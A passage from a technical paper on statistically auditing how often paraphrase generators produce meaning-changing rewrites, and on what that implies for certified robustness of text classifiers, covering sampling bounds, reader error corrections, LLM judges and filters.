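In every row, a generator with an η of 1 percent or more passes at most 5 percent of the time. A generator with an η of half the target will probably fail even the largest of these audits (last column), so a failed audit is not evidence that η exceeds the target.

Sampling may never produce an example of a very rare error. Nazeri and colleagues instead search for harmful outputs and add up the probabilities that the model gives to those they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful output, so it is a guaranteed lower bound. An auditor with access to the generator's probabilities could do the same with the invalid rewrites of one input. The search can prove that a generator produces invalid rewrites too often, but it gives no upper bound, because it may have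 missed some.

### Several rewrites of one input

When a generator returns five rewrites of each sentence, as Vicuna did, mistakes cluster within each set of five, so labeling a whole set is less informative than labeling five rewrites of different sentences. All five of Vicuna's rewrites of "Hair loss!" were in mock-archaic English, and whatever made the first go wrong probably affected the other four.

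Let ρ be the correlation between the validity of two rewrites of the same input. It is 0 if they are independent, and 1 if an input's rewrites are always all valid or all invalid. When readers label m rewrites of each input, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent draws by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. It comes from the variance of a sum: m rewrites contribute m variances plus m(m − 1) covariances, each of which is ρ times a variance. With five rewrites per input and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so 500 rewrites of 100 inputs are worth about 227 independent ones.

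If the sample contains enough invalid rewrites, the auditor can estimate ρ and use the reduced sample size to compute an approximate interval. If all 500 rewrites are valid, the data contain no information about ρ, but the auditor can get a bound that holds for any ρ by treating the sample as 100 independent draws, one per input. This bound is 3.0 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for 500 independent draws. It is valid because picking one rewrite at random from each input would have given a proper sample of 100, also with no invalid rewrites.

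To estimate the invalid fraction, labelling one rewrite from each of 500 inputs is better than labelling five from each of 100, provided that the developer has enough inputs. To estimate the share of inputs that have at least one invalid rewrite, it makes sense to sample inputs and label every rewrite on each input's list.

### Different kinds of edit

Many perturbation sets mix edits with very different error rates. In Casadio and colleagues' data, Vicuna wrote 12,223 of 44,013 altered versions of positive sentences about being human, or 28 percent, and simple rules produced the other 72 percent. An auditor can sample each kind separately and combine the rates according to these shares. The first annotator's rates of 20 percent for Vicuna and 0.9 percent for the rules give

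0.28 × 20 + 0.72 × 0.9 ≈ 6 percent

for the whole mixture, and the second annotator's give about 10 percent. Reporting only the combined figure would hide the fact that nearly all the first annotator's objections concerned one source.

Sampling each kind separately can also make the estimate more precise. For a fixed number of labels, the best allocation gives each kind a share proportional to its weight times its standard deviation, √(η(1 − η)). With the first annotator's rates, about 62 percent of the labels should go to Vicuna's rewrites. Typing errors almost never change a label, so reading hundreds of them adds little information.

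Sampling each kind of edit separately loses its advantage when the aim is a strict bound and failures are rare. One simple method for two kinds is to compute an upper bound for each at 97.5 percent confidence and take the weighted average. If readers label 150 rewrites of each kind and find none invalid, the combined bound is 2.4 percent, whereas 300 rewrites drawn from the mixture with none invalid give a bound of 1.0 percent. A plain random sample is therefore better for a single bound on the mixture. Separate bounds are worth the looser result if the developer might drop one kind of edit.

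### Stopping early

All these calculations assume that the auditor chose the sample size beforehand, but in practice people watch the results come in. The bound falls slowly while every rewrite is valid and jumps when an invalid one appears, as Nazeri and colleagues illustrate with harmful outputs. An auditor who keeps sampling until the bound looks good will sometimes stop when it is low only by chance.

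The table of sample sizes shows how this happens. Suppose an auditor plans to stop at 299 rewrites but finds one invalid, continues to 473 in the hope of finding no more, and continues to 628 if that fails. Each row has an error rate of at most 5 percent by itself, but with three chances to pass, a generator with an η of exactly 1 percent passes about 9 percent of audits. Declaring the audit failed at the first invalid rewrite doesn't raise the error rate, because it gives a bad generator no extra chance to pass.

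An anytime-valid bound allows the auditor to look after every label. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. To test whether η is below 1 percent, the auditor guesses a plausible true rate, say 0.2 percent, and updates the score after each rewrite:

- if the rewrite is valid, multiply by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008;
- if it is invalid, multiply by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.

Each factor is the probability of the result under the guess divided by its probability if η were 1 percent. If η is 1 percent or more, the score does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and conclude with 95 percent confidence that η is below 1 percent.

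This takes 373 rewrites if none is invalid, compared with 299 in the fixed plan, and each invalid rewrite adds about 200 more. A bad guess for the true rate lengthens the audit but does not make its conclusion unsafe. To get a bound instead of a yes-or-no answer, the auditor can keep a score for every candidate value of η above the guess and rule out each value whose score reaches 20.

### When readers make mistakes

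So far the calculations have treated the readers' labels as correct. If readers sometimes err, the share of rewrites they mark invalid, p, differs from η. Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity, Se, is the probability that a reader marks an invalid rewrite invalid, and specificity, Sp, is the probability that a reader marks a valid rewrite valid. The marked rewrites are a mixture of correct catches and false alarms:

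p = η·Se + (1 − η)(1 − Sp).

Solving for η gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening tests:

η = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose readers mark 6 percent of the rewrites invalid, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. The invalid fraction η is then 0.03/0.87, or about 3.4 percent. Of 1,000 rewrites, about 34 are invalid. The readers catch about 31 of these but also mark about 29 of the 966 valid ones, so nearly half of the rewrites they mark are valid. The earlier adjustment for misread film reviews is the same correction with sensitivity and specificity both set to 88.8 percent.

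When invalid rewrites are rare, specificity matters most. Readers with 97 percent specificity will mark about 3 percent of the rewrites as invalid even if the generator is perfect, so their raw count cannot show that η is below 1 percent.

To measure the two accuracies, the auditor needs control texts with labels that a careful panel has already settled. The uncertainty about the accuracies then carries over into the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance for the same correction applied to a language model's judgements:

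[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − η)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + η²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where m₀ is the number of valid controls and m₁ the number of invalid ones. With 1,000 rewrites, 200 valid controls and 100 invalid ones, the corrected 3.4 percent has a margin of 3.1 points either way, and 70 percent of the variance comes from the 200 valid controls. Raising their number to 1,000 cuts the margin to 2.1 points. (Lee and colleagues also adjust the formula for small samples, which these figures leave out.) Their rule for dividing a fixed number of controls recommends about nine valid ones for every invalid one in this example.

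The controls should resemble the generator's own output. Invalid controls that only swap "good" for "bad" are easy to spot, whereas a real error may be as small as Vicuna's change from "you" to "it". Readers' sensitivity measured on such easy controls would be higher than their sensitivity in the audit, so the corrected estimate of η would be too low.

False alarms only make the upper bound too high, so a developer who ignores them errs on the safe side, but missed invalid rewrites make it too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were before applying the rule of three to a study that found no side effects. Since p is at least η·Se, the auditor can bound η by dividing the bound on p by the sensitivity. If readers catch only 60 percent of invalid rewrites, 299 rewrites without a marked failure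 support a bound of 1.7 percent instead of 1 percent, and a bound of 1 percent requires 498 such rewrites.

### Unsure answers and second readers

Some rewrites have no obvious label, and the rule for counting them can matter more than the sample size. For Vicuna's 50 medical rewrites, counting the second annotator's 13 "unsure" answers as valid gives a one-sided upper bound of 5.8 percent on the invalid fraction, while counting them as invalid gives about 38 percent. For the questions about being human, counting "unsure" answers as invalid instead of valid raises that annotator's estimate only from 24 to 30 percent.

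An auditor should decide how to count "unsure" labels before seeing the results, and report the invalid fraction with and without those labels counted as invalid. Counting them as invalid is the cautious choice for an upper bound. A large gap between the two figures means the labelling instructions are too vague, and more labels will not close it. Written rules for common borderline cases might close it, for example a rule on whether a question about computers in general counts as a question about the chatbot.

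Having several people label each rewrite reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Suppose three readers each have a specificity of 97 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, specificity rises to 99.7 percent and sensitivity to 97.2 percent. False alarms on a perfect generator fall from 3 percent to under 0.3 percent. The third reader only needs to see the rewrites on which the first two disagree, since two matching votes already form a majority.

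Rechecking only the rewrites that the first reader marked invalid takes less work. A rewrite then counts as invalid only if both readers reject it. This removes nearly all false alarms, but it lowers sensitivity from 90 to 81 percent because both readers must catch an invalid rewrite. Missing more invalid rewrites favours the generator, so a developer should not use this method for an upper bound without correcting for the lower sensitivity.

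Readers' errors are often not independent. All three may misread a misleading rewrite in the same way, and a vote won't correct the error. Adjudication, in which the readers see each other's reasons and then settle on a label, can catch such errors if at least one reader noticed the problem. It can't supply a correct label where the task doesn't define one, as with some of the questions about being human.

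### Adding a language-model judge

A language model can label 10,000 rewrites for less than people would charge to label a few hundred. But its errors can bias the estimate of the invalid fraction, just as an inaccurate human reader's can, and labelling more rewrites does not reduce that bias. The auditor therefore also has people label a random subset of the sample and uses their labels to correct the model's estimate.

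*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for correcting a model's estimates with a human-labeled sample, without making assumptions about the model. Suppose a model judge marks 6.0 percent of 10,000 rewrites invalid. On another 500 rewrites from the same source, the judge marks 6.4 percent invalid and people mark 3.6 percent. The judge overcounts by 2.8 percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 6.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 percent.

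The correction adds noise of its own. According to *PPI++* (2023), the original method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone if the judge is inaccurate. *PPI++* multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on the 500 + λ × (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 500).

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, so the auditor can choose the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. In the example, the best λ is about 0.49, and the estimate becomes 3.6 + 0.49 × (6.0 − 6.4) = 3.4 percent.

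Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method for yes-or-no labels. They prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The table applies their formulas to a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity, assuming a true η of 3.4 percent, 10,000 judge labels and 500 human labels, except in the last row, which uses the standard formula for stratified samples.

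| Use of the 500 human labels | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction of the judge | ±1.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.6 |
| The same with the best λ | ±1.2 |
| Human sample stratified by the judge's verdict | ±0.8 |

Two of the methods gain nothing here from a judge that looks accurate, because its false alarms are almost as numerous as the invalid rewrites it is supposed to find. With the best λ, the 500 human labels are equivalent to about 870. Lee and colleagues derive how good a judge must be before the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using the same human labels for a direct estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, each must be at least 89 percent when η is 20 percent, 97.3 percent when η is 3 percent and 99.0 percent when η is 1 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people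 vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, reached the required accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The method in the last row of the table instead uses the judge to sort the rewrites into flagged and unflagged groups. People label a random sample from each group, here 173 flagged rewrites and 327 unflagged ones, and the auditor weights each group's invalid rate by the group's size. This directs human effort to the group where invalid rewrites are common. The auditor still needs labels from the unflagged group, because checking only flagged rewrites would leave out the invalid ones the judge missed. The other formulas require labels from a random sample, so the auditor cannot use hand-picked ones in them.

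All of these margins are too optimistic for rare errors because they rely on normal approximations. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a judge to test whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold, and widen the test's safety margin to allow for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. They describe their control of false approvals as guaranteed in finite samples, but the theorem includes an error term that shrinks only as the number of human-labelled failures grows. Their simulations used a threshold of 25 percent with 100 human labels. At an η of 1 percent, 100 labels would contain about one invalid rewrite, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds when failures are rare.

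A judge also saves little work when the target is very low. Suppose it flags 6 percent of the rewrites and people find all of those valid. They would still have to read about 2,800 unflagged rewrites, and find none invalid, to show that η is below 0.1 percent. Planted errors could show how many the judge misses, but only if they are as hard to spot as the generator's own errors.

The judge must also differ from any model that has already filtered the rewrites. If the pipeline has discarded every rewrite that a model labels invalid, the same model will label almost none of the rest invalid, whatever the true η. Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on separate data, because trying several judges on the audit sample and keeping the most favourable one makes false approvals more likely.

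A developer who switches to a new generator may want to reuse the old human labels. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction allows this even if the new generator has a different error rate, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that sensitivity and specificity can differ greatly between generators. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, and the correction with shared human labels estimated that Gemma was 22 or 33 points less accurate than Qwen, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded a tie.

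The same could easily happen with rewrites, because a stronger generator's remaining errors are likely to be subtler and the judge may miss more of them. Each new generator therefore needs its own human-labelled sample. Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, along with their sum minus 1. When this last value is near zero, the judge is barely better than chance. The best λ then approaches zero, and the audit relies almost entirely on its human labels.

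## What a bound on the invalid fraction guarantees

Suppose an audit shows, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 1 percent of a generator's rewrites are invalid. The guarantee that a certified classifier is correct on every member of S(x) still fails wherever S(x) contains an invalid member. But the developer can now justify the weaker claim that the classifier rarely mislabels a randomly generated rewrite.

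### The error rate on random rewrites

Let η(x) be the invalid fraction for a single input x. Suppose that f has a certificate at x, that f labels x correctly, and that the generator's rewrites all belong to S(x). Then f(x') = f(x) = O(x) for every rewrite x', so f is wrong about x' exactly when O(x') ≠ O(x). Its error rate on random rewrites of x is therefore

P(f(x') ≠ O(x')) = P(O(x') ≠ O(x)) = η(x).

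The right-hand side does not depend on f. Two classifiers that are both certified and correct at x make exactly the same mistakes on its rewrites, whatever their training. A developer who wants fewer mistakes there has to change the set or give up the certificate. (If f mislabels x itself, it also mislabels every valid member, so its error rate is at least 1 − η(x).)

An auditor who has human labels could skip the certificate, run f on the same rewrites and count its mistakes, which would also bound the average error. But the certificate also guarantees that f mislabels no valid rewrite in S(x), so an attacker can't find one, whereas a test on a few hundred rewrites could easily miss one. An auditor can also use each method to check the other, because if f disagrees with the readers about a rewrite in S(x) that they consider valid, either the certificate is false or the readers have made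 a mistake.

### Why the audit should sample certified inputs

Averaging the identity over all certified inputs that f labels correctly shows that f's average error rate on their rewrites equals the average of η(x) over those inputs. The audit should therefore sample from these inputs.

An audit of the whole pool gives a weaker result. Suppose η is 1 percent for the pool, and f is certified and correct on 40 percent of the inputs. If all the invalid rewrites come from that 40 percent, the invalid fraction there is 1/0.4, or 2.5 percent.

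Certification can raise or lower the invalid fraction among certified inputs. An input is excluded if the classifier correctly changes its prediction when a rewrite changes the label, but it can still be certified if the prediction stays the same. So although η(x) is the same for every classifier, its average over certified inputs depends on the classifier, and a bound for one classifier may not hold for another.

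An auditor who has already labelled a sample from the whole pool can discard the rewrites of uncertified inputs and recalculate the bound from the rest. If 400 of 1,000 labelled rewrites remain and none is invalid, the upper bound on the invalid fraction for certified inputs is 0.75 percent at 95 percent confidence. This works only if nobody used the labels to train or choose the classifier.

### The claim in full

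Let U be the audited upper bound and α the probability that the audit produces a bound that is too low. The developer can then claim, with confidence 1 − α:

If we draw an input at random from those that f labels correctly and has a certificate for, and the audited generator rewrites it once, the probability that f mislabels the rewrite is at most U. Such a mistake can occur only when the rewrite is an invalid member of the perturbation set.

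This version assumes that the certificates are exact and that the readers' labels are correct. A certificate from randomized smoothing can be false with some probability β. The developer can use the union bound to claim that every certificate holds, because the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, even if the failures are related. For 95 percent confidence overall, the developer might allow a 2.5 percent chance of error for the audit and 2.5 percent for all the certificates together. The audit then needs 368 rewrites instead of 299, with none invalid, to show that η is below 1 percent. With 1,000 inputs to certify, β must be at most 0.000025 for each.

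*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) divides its permitted failure probability in the same way. It certifies rules for when a language model should decline to answer, using half of that probability to bound each of two kinds of mistake. It fixes the rules on separate data before calculating the bounds.

A typical β is much larger, such as the 0.001 used in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026). For 1,000 inputs, the union bound is then 1, so it gives no guarantee that all the certificates are true. The developer can instead accept that a few certificates may be false and add them to the error rate. If c is the certified accuracy, false certificates raise the bound by at most β/c. With β = 0.001 and c = 40 percent, a 1 percent bound becomes 1.25 percent. A smoothed classifier also has to estimate its vote again for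 each new text, which adds another small chance of error.

When f is deployed, we don't know whether it has labelled a new input x correctly. Let e be f's error rate on certified originals. f can mislabel a rewrite only if it was wrong about x or the rewrite is invalid, so its error rate on rewrites is at most e + η. If f is wrong on 2 percent of certified originals and η is 1 percent, it mislabels at most 3 percent of the rewrites.

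### Attackers choose their rewrites

The bound applies to random rewrites, but an attacker can pick the worst one. If each of 20 positions in a sentence can hold any of five words, the sentence has 5²⁰ versions, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. Even if only 0.1 percent are invalid, a certified classifier is sure to mislabel about 9.5 × 10¹⁰ of them.

Finding an invalid rewrite takes little effort. If η(x) is 0.1 percent, 1,000 independent rewrites have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. The attacker doesn't need access to the classifier, because the certificate guarantees that the label won't change.

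Invalid rewrites may also make up a much larger share of the perturbation set than η, because η weights each rewrite by its probability. A language model might give 99.9 percent of its probability to a few hundred valid paraphrases and spread the rest over millions of invalid ones. Its η would be 0.1 percent even though nearly all its possible outputs were invalid.

The audit provides some protection against a weak attacker. If an attacker uses the generator to produce k rewrites of a random certified input and submits the worst, the probability that any of them is invalid is at most kη. With an η of 0.1 percent and ten rewrites, this is 1 percent. The same bound applies to a user who asks for five paraphrases and picks a favourite. The bound becomes useless once k approaches 1/η.

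### An average can hide bad inputs

The mean η can be 1 percent because every input has an η(x) of 1 percent, because 10 percent of inputs have an η(x) of 10 percent and the rest have none, or because 1 percent of inputs have only invalid rewrites and the rest have none. Markov's inequality limits the share of inputs with an η(x) of at least t to the mean divided by t. If the mean is 1 percent, at most 10 percent of inputs can have an η(x) of 10 percent or more, since a larger share would by itself push the mean above 1 percent.

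These cases all produce invalid rewrites at the same rate, so an audit cannot distinguish them by labeling one rewrite per input, but it can by labeling two independent rewrites per input. Among 1,000 inputs, the expected number with both rewrites invalid is 0.1 if η(x) is 1 percent everywhere, 1 in the second case and 10 in the third. An auditor who finds several such pairs has good reason to look for a type of input that the generator handles badly.

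Bounding η(x) separately for each input takes many more labels. Nazeri and colleagues calculate their bounds for one fixed prompt at a time, so their results do not average over easy and hard prompts. Doing the same for rewrites would take at least 299 labels per input to show that η(x) is below 1 percent. For 1,000 inputs, that is at least 299,000 labels, and more if all the bounds must hold at once.

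### A new generator or prompt

The audited bound applies only to one distribution of inputs and rewrites. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, state a similar condition for certificates that bound how often a safety judge misclassifies a generator's responses. The generator's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and distribution of prompts must all stay the same. If a change alters the distribution, the developer must recompute the certificate.

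Total variation distance measures how far a bound can move. For two distributions P and Q over pairs of an input and a rewrite, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(u) − Q(u)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs u. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q can give to any event. Drawing an invalid rewrite is such an event, so

η_Q ≤ η_P + TV(P, Q).

If the audited bound is 1 percent and the distance is 0.03, η is at most 4 percent after the change. The distance for pairs is at most the distance between the two input distributions plus the average distance between the two generators' rewrites of the same input. The certificate covers the new rewrites only if they belong to the S(x) that the verifier checked.

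In practice the distance is often too large for the bound to be useful. If a new prompt makes the generator begin every rewrite with "please", which it never did before, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, even though the rewrites may be as valid as before.

*GenOS* (Priami, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing classes of outputs instead of exact texts. It concerns AI coding systems, where a developer might want to know whether changing the prompt changes how the generated programs behave. Two programs count as the same output if they behave alike for the chosen purpose. For rewrites, the classes would be "valid" and "invalid", and the distance would be the difference between the old and new η.

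Measuring that difference still requires labels for the new rewrites. With two classes, Priami's general formula requires about 101,500 samples from each prompt to estimate the distance to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence. A new audit needs as few as 299 samples, so repeating the audit makes more sense than measuring the distance.

### Texts in the region that the generator did not write

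When the certificate covers a region of embeddings, some of the generator's rewrites may fall outside it. The identity does not apply to those rewrites, so the error rate is at most η(x) plus the probability that a rewrite falls outside. In the chatbot experiments, more than half of the word-level edits fell outside every box, which would make this bound useless. An auditor can avoid the problem by computing each rewrite's embedding and having people label only the rewrites that fall inside the region. The bound then applies to those rewrites.

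The region also contains the embeddings of sentences that a user might write but the generator would not, and an audit of the generator's output provides no evidence about those sentences' labels. The identity holds for any distribution of texts inside the region, but the invalid fraction can vary between distributions. To estimate it for users' messages, the auditor would have to collect and label real messages that fall inside certified regions.

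Fitting the region more closely to real data reduces the empty space in it, but does not show whether its points keep the input's meaning. Niazi and colleagues fit such regions for images and image embeddings. They find the 500 nearest neighbours of an input, measure the directions in which they vary, and certify an ellipsoid that is long in those directions and narrow in the others. Their example of a meaningful variation is a lesion on an X-ray that is slightly larger or smaller. This change should not affect the label if the task is to detect a lesion, but it could if the task is to grade the lesion's size. Because they choose neighbours by distance and not by label, some of the variation may be between classes.

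Their ellipsoid is also flat, because 500 neighbours can vary in at most 499 directions, while a photograph may have tens of thousands of values. A new photograph will therefore almost never lie exactly inside it. The proof still holds for the points in the ellipsoid, but we can conclude little from it about the next real image.

### Certificates that claim only a probability

A developer can certify a probability from the start instead of proving a worst-case statement and then weakening it with an audit. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) defines probabilistic robustness at x as a limit κ on the share of nearby inputs that the classifier does not label y, the label of x. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents robustness to most perturbations as a compromise between ordinary training, which leaves classifiers brittle, and worst-case training, which can be too conservative.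 Estimating a probability can also be faster than exact verification. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) tests a sampling method that came within 1 percent of an exact verifier's results in minutes instead of hours, and then extends it to the embeddings of language models.

A perfect classifier fails a worst-case certificate if the learned perturbation set contains even one invalid member. Probabilistic robustness is a weaker requirement that removes this defect, because a perfect classifier satisfies it as long as the invalid fraction η(x) is at most κ.

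But the definition uses the label of x for every rewrite, as the constant-in-the-ball risk does. If f disagrees with that label on at most a share κ of rewrites, its true error rate is at most κ + η(x), so the developer needs the audit here too.

How much this matters depends on the edits. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* certifies that a model will answer correctly on at least 90 percent of random changes to a prompt. The changes alter the prompt's format or add invisible characters, markup or typing errors. The method certified between 8 and 32 percent of examples, depending on the model and the kind of change, and between 14 and 64 percent after a correction to the model's outputs. A different layout very rarely changes the right answer, so keeping the original's label is reasonable for most of these edits, but it is much less safe for paraphrases.

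Other certificates do not inherit labels. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce a programming language in which a developer describes a distribution of prompts and defines acceptable behaviour. The system samples prompts, checks each response and computes a confidence interval for the probability of acceptable behaviour. They regard isolated failures as inevitable with so many possible prompts, so they make no claim about all of them. The distribution can imitate an attacker. For one set of adversarial prompts, they found with 95 percent confidence that the language model Qwen-3 (4B) reveals private email information at least 24 percent of the time. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who departs from the distribution.

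Chaudhary et al., Nazeri et al. and Lamb et al. all judge each output on its own content, which avoids wrongly assigning it another text's label, but their guarantees depend on the judge. Nazeri et al. allow the judge to be a word list, a trained classifier or human moderators. Their mathematics works equally well with a bad judge, but the bound then applies to what that judge classifies as harmful.

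### Conformal prediction with paraphrases

Conformal prediction instead guarantees that the set of labels it outputs contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. The developer scores each example in a labelled sample, giving a high score when the model assigns the correct label a low probability. With 99 examples and a 90 percent target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the sample, the score of its correct label is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores, so it is at or below the threshold 90 percent of the time.

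Rewording the new input breaks this argument, because its score no longer comes from the same distribution. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, try to restore it for multiple-choice questions by averaging each score over six paraphrases of the question. Their theorem requires "distributional closedness", which means that a paraphrase of x must have the same distribution of further paraphrases as x itself. The averaged scores of original and reworded questions are then comparable. If the distributions differ by an average total variation distance of ε, coverage with m paraphrases can change by at most mε. For six paraphrases and an ε of 1 percent, this bound is 6 percentage points.

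Xin and colleagues acknowledge that neither version of the theorem shows that their system meets the condition. They therefore measured coverage after setting the threshold on original questions and rewording only the test questions. The target was 90 percent, and average coverage over three runs was 85.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and between 87.6 and 93.1 percent on four other datasets.

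Closedness also does not constrain meaning. A generator that receives either "the film was good" or "the film was bad" and returns each of the two with equal probability satisfies the condition perfectly, although half of its rewrites are invalid.

The experiments label each paraphrase with the answer to its original question, so the 90 percent refers to how often the sets contain that answer. If a share η of the reworded questions have a different correct answer, the guaranteed coverage of the correct answer is 1 − α − η, where α is now the permitted miss rate of 10 percent. An η of 5 percent would reduce the guarantee from 90 to 85 percent. Rewording the calibration questions as well makes the two distributions match again, but it does not correct the labels, because the threshold is then also based on inherited answers.

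Xin and colleagues checked the paraphrases with automatic similarity scores and report no human labels. Paraphrases by Qwen3-8B averaged between 0.81 and 0.87 on two datasets (1 means identical embeddings), but only 0.54 to 0.59 on HellaSwag, whose questions are longer. They attribute the low scores to the length and variety of the texts, which is plausible, but lost content would also lower them. The model that wrote the six paraphrases was given neither the answer options nor any accompanying passage, so it had no information about which details distinguished the options. When the model that reworded the test questions failed, the system prompted it for a single line of at most 20 words, and a line that short could easily omit a condition from a long question. Some of the missing coverage on MMLU may therefore come from questions whose correct answer had changed.

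Here too, the average obscures low coverage on some types of question. Xin and colleagues grouped similar questions and used a version of the method that adapts its threshold to each group. Coverage was still below 85 percent in 13 groups, and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded the 90 percent target in all 13.

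## Repairs to the set, the claim and the classifier

A bound on the invalid fraction shows how often a certified classifier will be wrong, but it leaves the invalid members in the set. A developer can try to remove them, change the claim so that they no longer make it false, or have the classifier abstain near them. Each repair has drawbacks and still depends on someone judging what the rewrites mean.

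### Discarding dissimilar rewrites

The simplest repair is a similarity filter. Casadio and colleagues embedded every rewrite and kept it only if its cosine similarity with the original was above 0.6. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Depending on the embedding model, the filter kept between 67 and 82 percent of Vicuna's rewrites of questions about being human. It also kept about 99 percent of the word-level edits, some of which were negations. Keeping negations does little harm in this task, because someone who writes "Aren't you a chatbot?" is still asking whether they are talking to a chatbot. With film reviews, a filter that misses negation would leave the most damaging rewrites in the set.

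Nobody checked whether the discarded rewrites were the invalid ones, and the human ratings give some reason for doubt. On the medical questions, the filter removed only 7 to 9 percent of Vicuna's rewrites, although each annotator rated more than a quarter of the sample as dissimilar in meaning. If the sample was typical, most of the rewrites the annotators considered dissimilar passed the filter.

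Chiang and Lee show why this happens. They replaced between one and ten words in news stories and compared the sentence embeddings before and after. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher even when the replacements were random common words, and many attacks use a threshold of about 0.85 or lower. The scores for valid and invalid replacements overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Comparing single words worked better for antonyms, at least in a vector space designed to push antonyms apart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this comparison scored 0.98 at separating correct synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 at separating correct synonyms from synonyms in the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee recommend sentence encoders that respond to small changes of meaning, along with human checks.

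Filtering made more boxes verifiable. With the BERT-based embedding model, which gave the best verification results, the share of verified boxes around questions about being human rose from 15.9 to 21.9 percent. But the number of verified boxes that contained a sentence of the other class also rose, from one to three out of 3,400. These counts are too small to show that filtering does harm, and they may also have been affected by the researchers retraining the network on the filtered boxes. A plausible explanation for the rise is that smaller boxes are easier to verify, including those that contain a sentence the network gets wrong.

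Even a good filter may not be enough if the generator makes many mistakes. Suppose 20 percent of rewrites are invalid, and a filter removes 80 percent of these along with 10 percent of the valid ones. Of 1,000 rewrites, 40 invalid and 720 valid ones remain, so η is still 5.3 percent. To bring it below 1 percent, the filter would have to catch more than 96 percent of the invalid rewrites, and checking this requires an audit of the rewrites that pass.

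Filtering also doesn't remove unsampled texts that fall inside the region. A tighter shape can exclude some of them. Casadio and colleagues tried zonotopes, which have parallel opposite faces like a box but can slant to fit the points more closely. On the medical questions, the verifier CORA verified 56 percent of the zonotopes and 29 percent of the boxes. But the more precise verifiers don't support zonotopes in practice, and one of them, Marabou, verified 82 percent of the boxes. The developer therefore has to choose between a tighter region and a stronger verifier. In either case, the region still contains any invalid rewrite used to define it.

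### Entailment filters

An entailment filter uses a model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. It keeps a rewrite only if the rewrite and the original follow from each other. "The film was bad" fails because it contradicts "the film was good". Vicuna's rewrite about headaches and low blood sugar should also fail, because the user's question doesn't imply that low blood sugar is the cause.

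The second example also shows a drawback of entailment filters, because that rewrite is still a medical question and therefore valid for the filter that Casadio and colleagues built. An entailment filter tests meaning more strictly than a coarse task requires, so the certificate covers fewer valid rewordings. Entailment is also a relation between statements, so the developer would first have to turn a question such as "are you one?" into something like "the user asks whether the chatbot is human".

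The repair depends on the entailment model being right, but that model is itself a text classifier and can miss changes of meaning, as BERT appeared to do in Chen and colleagues' antonym attacks. The risk is greater when a generator learns to get past the filter, as Roth and colleagues' paraphraser did with an automatic check for contradictions.

A panel of language models can replace the entailment model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* used three models to check whether generated edits preserved or changed the meaning of short questions. Every pair of models agreed closely, with a kappa of at least 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison with human labels.

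### Choosing the radius on audit data

A developer can also shrink the whole set. With Wong and Kolter's generator, this means reducing the radius ε of the ball of latent vectors. With a language model, it could mean permitting fewer changed words or raising a similarity threshold. By auditing the set at several radii, the developer can find how large it can be before invalid members become common.

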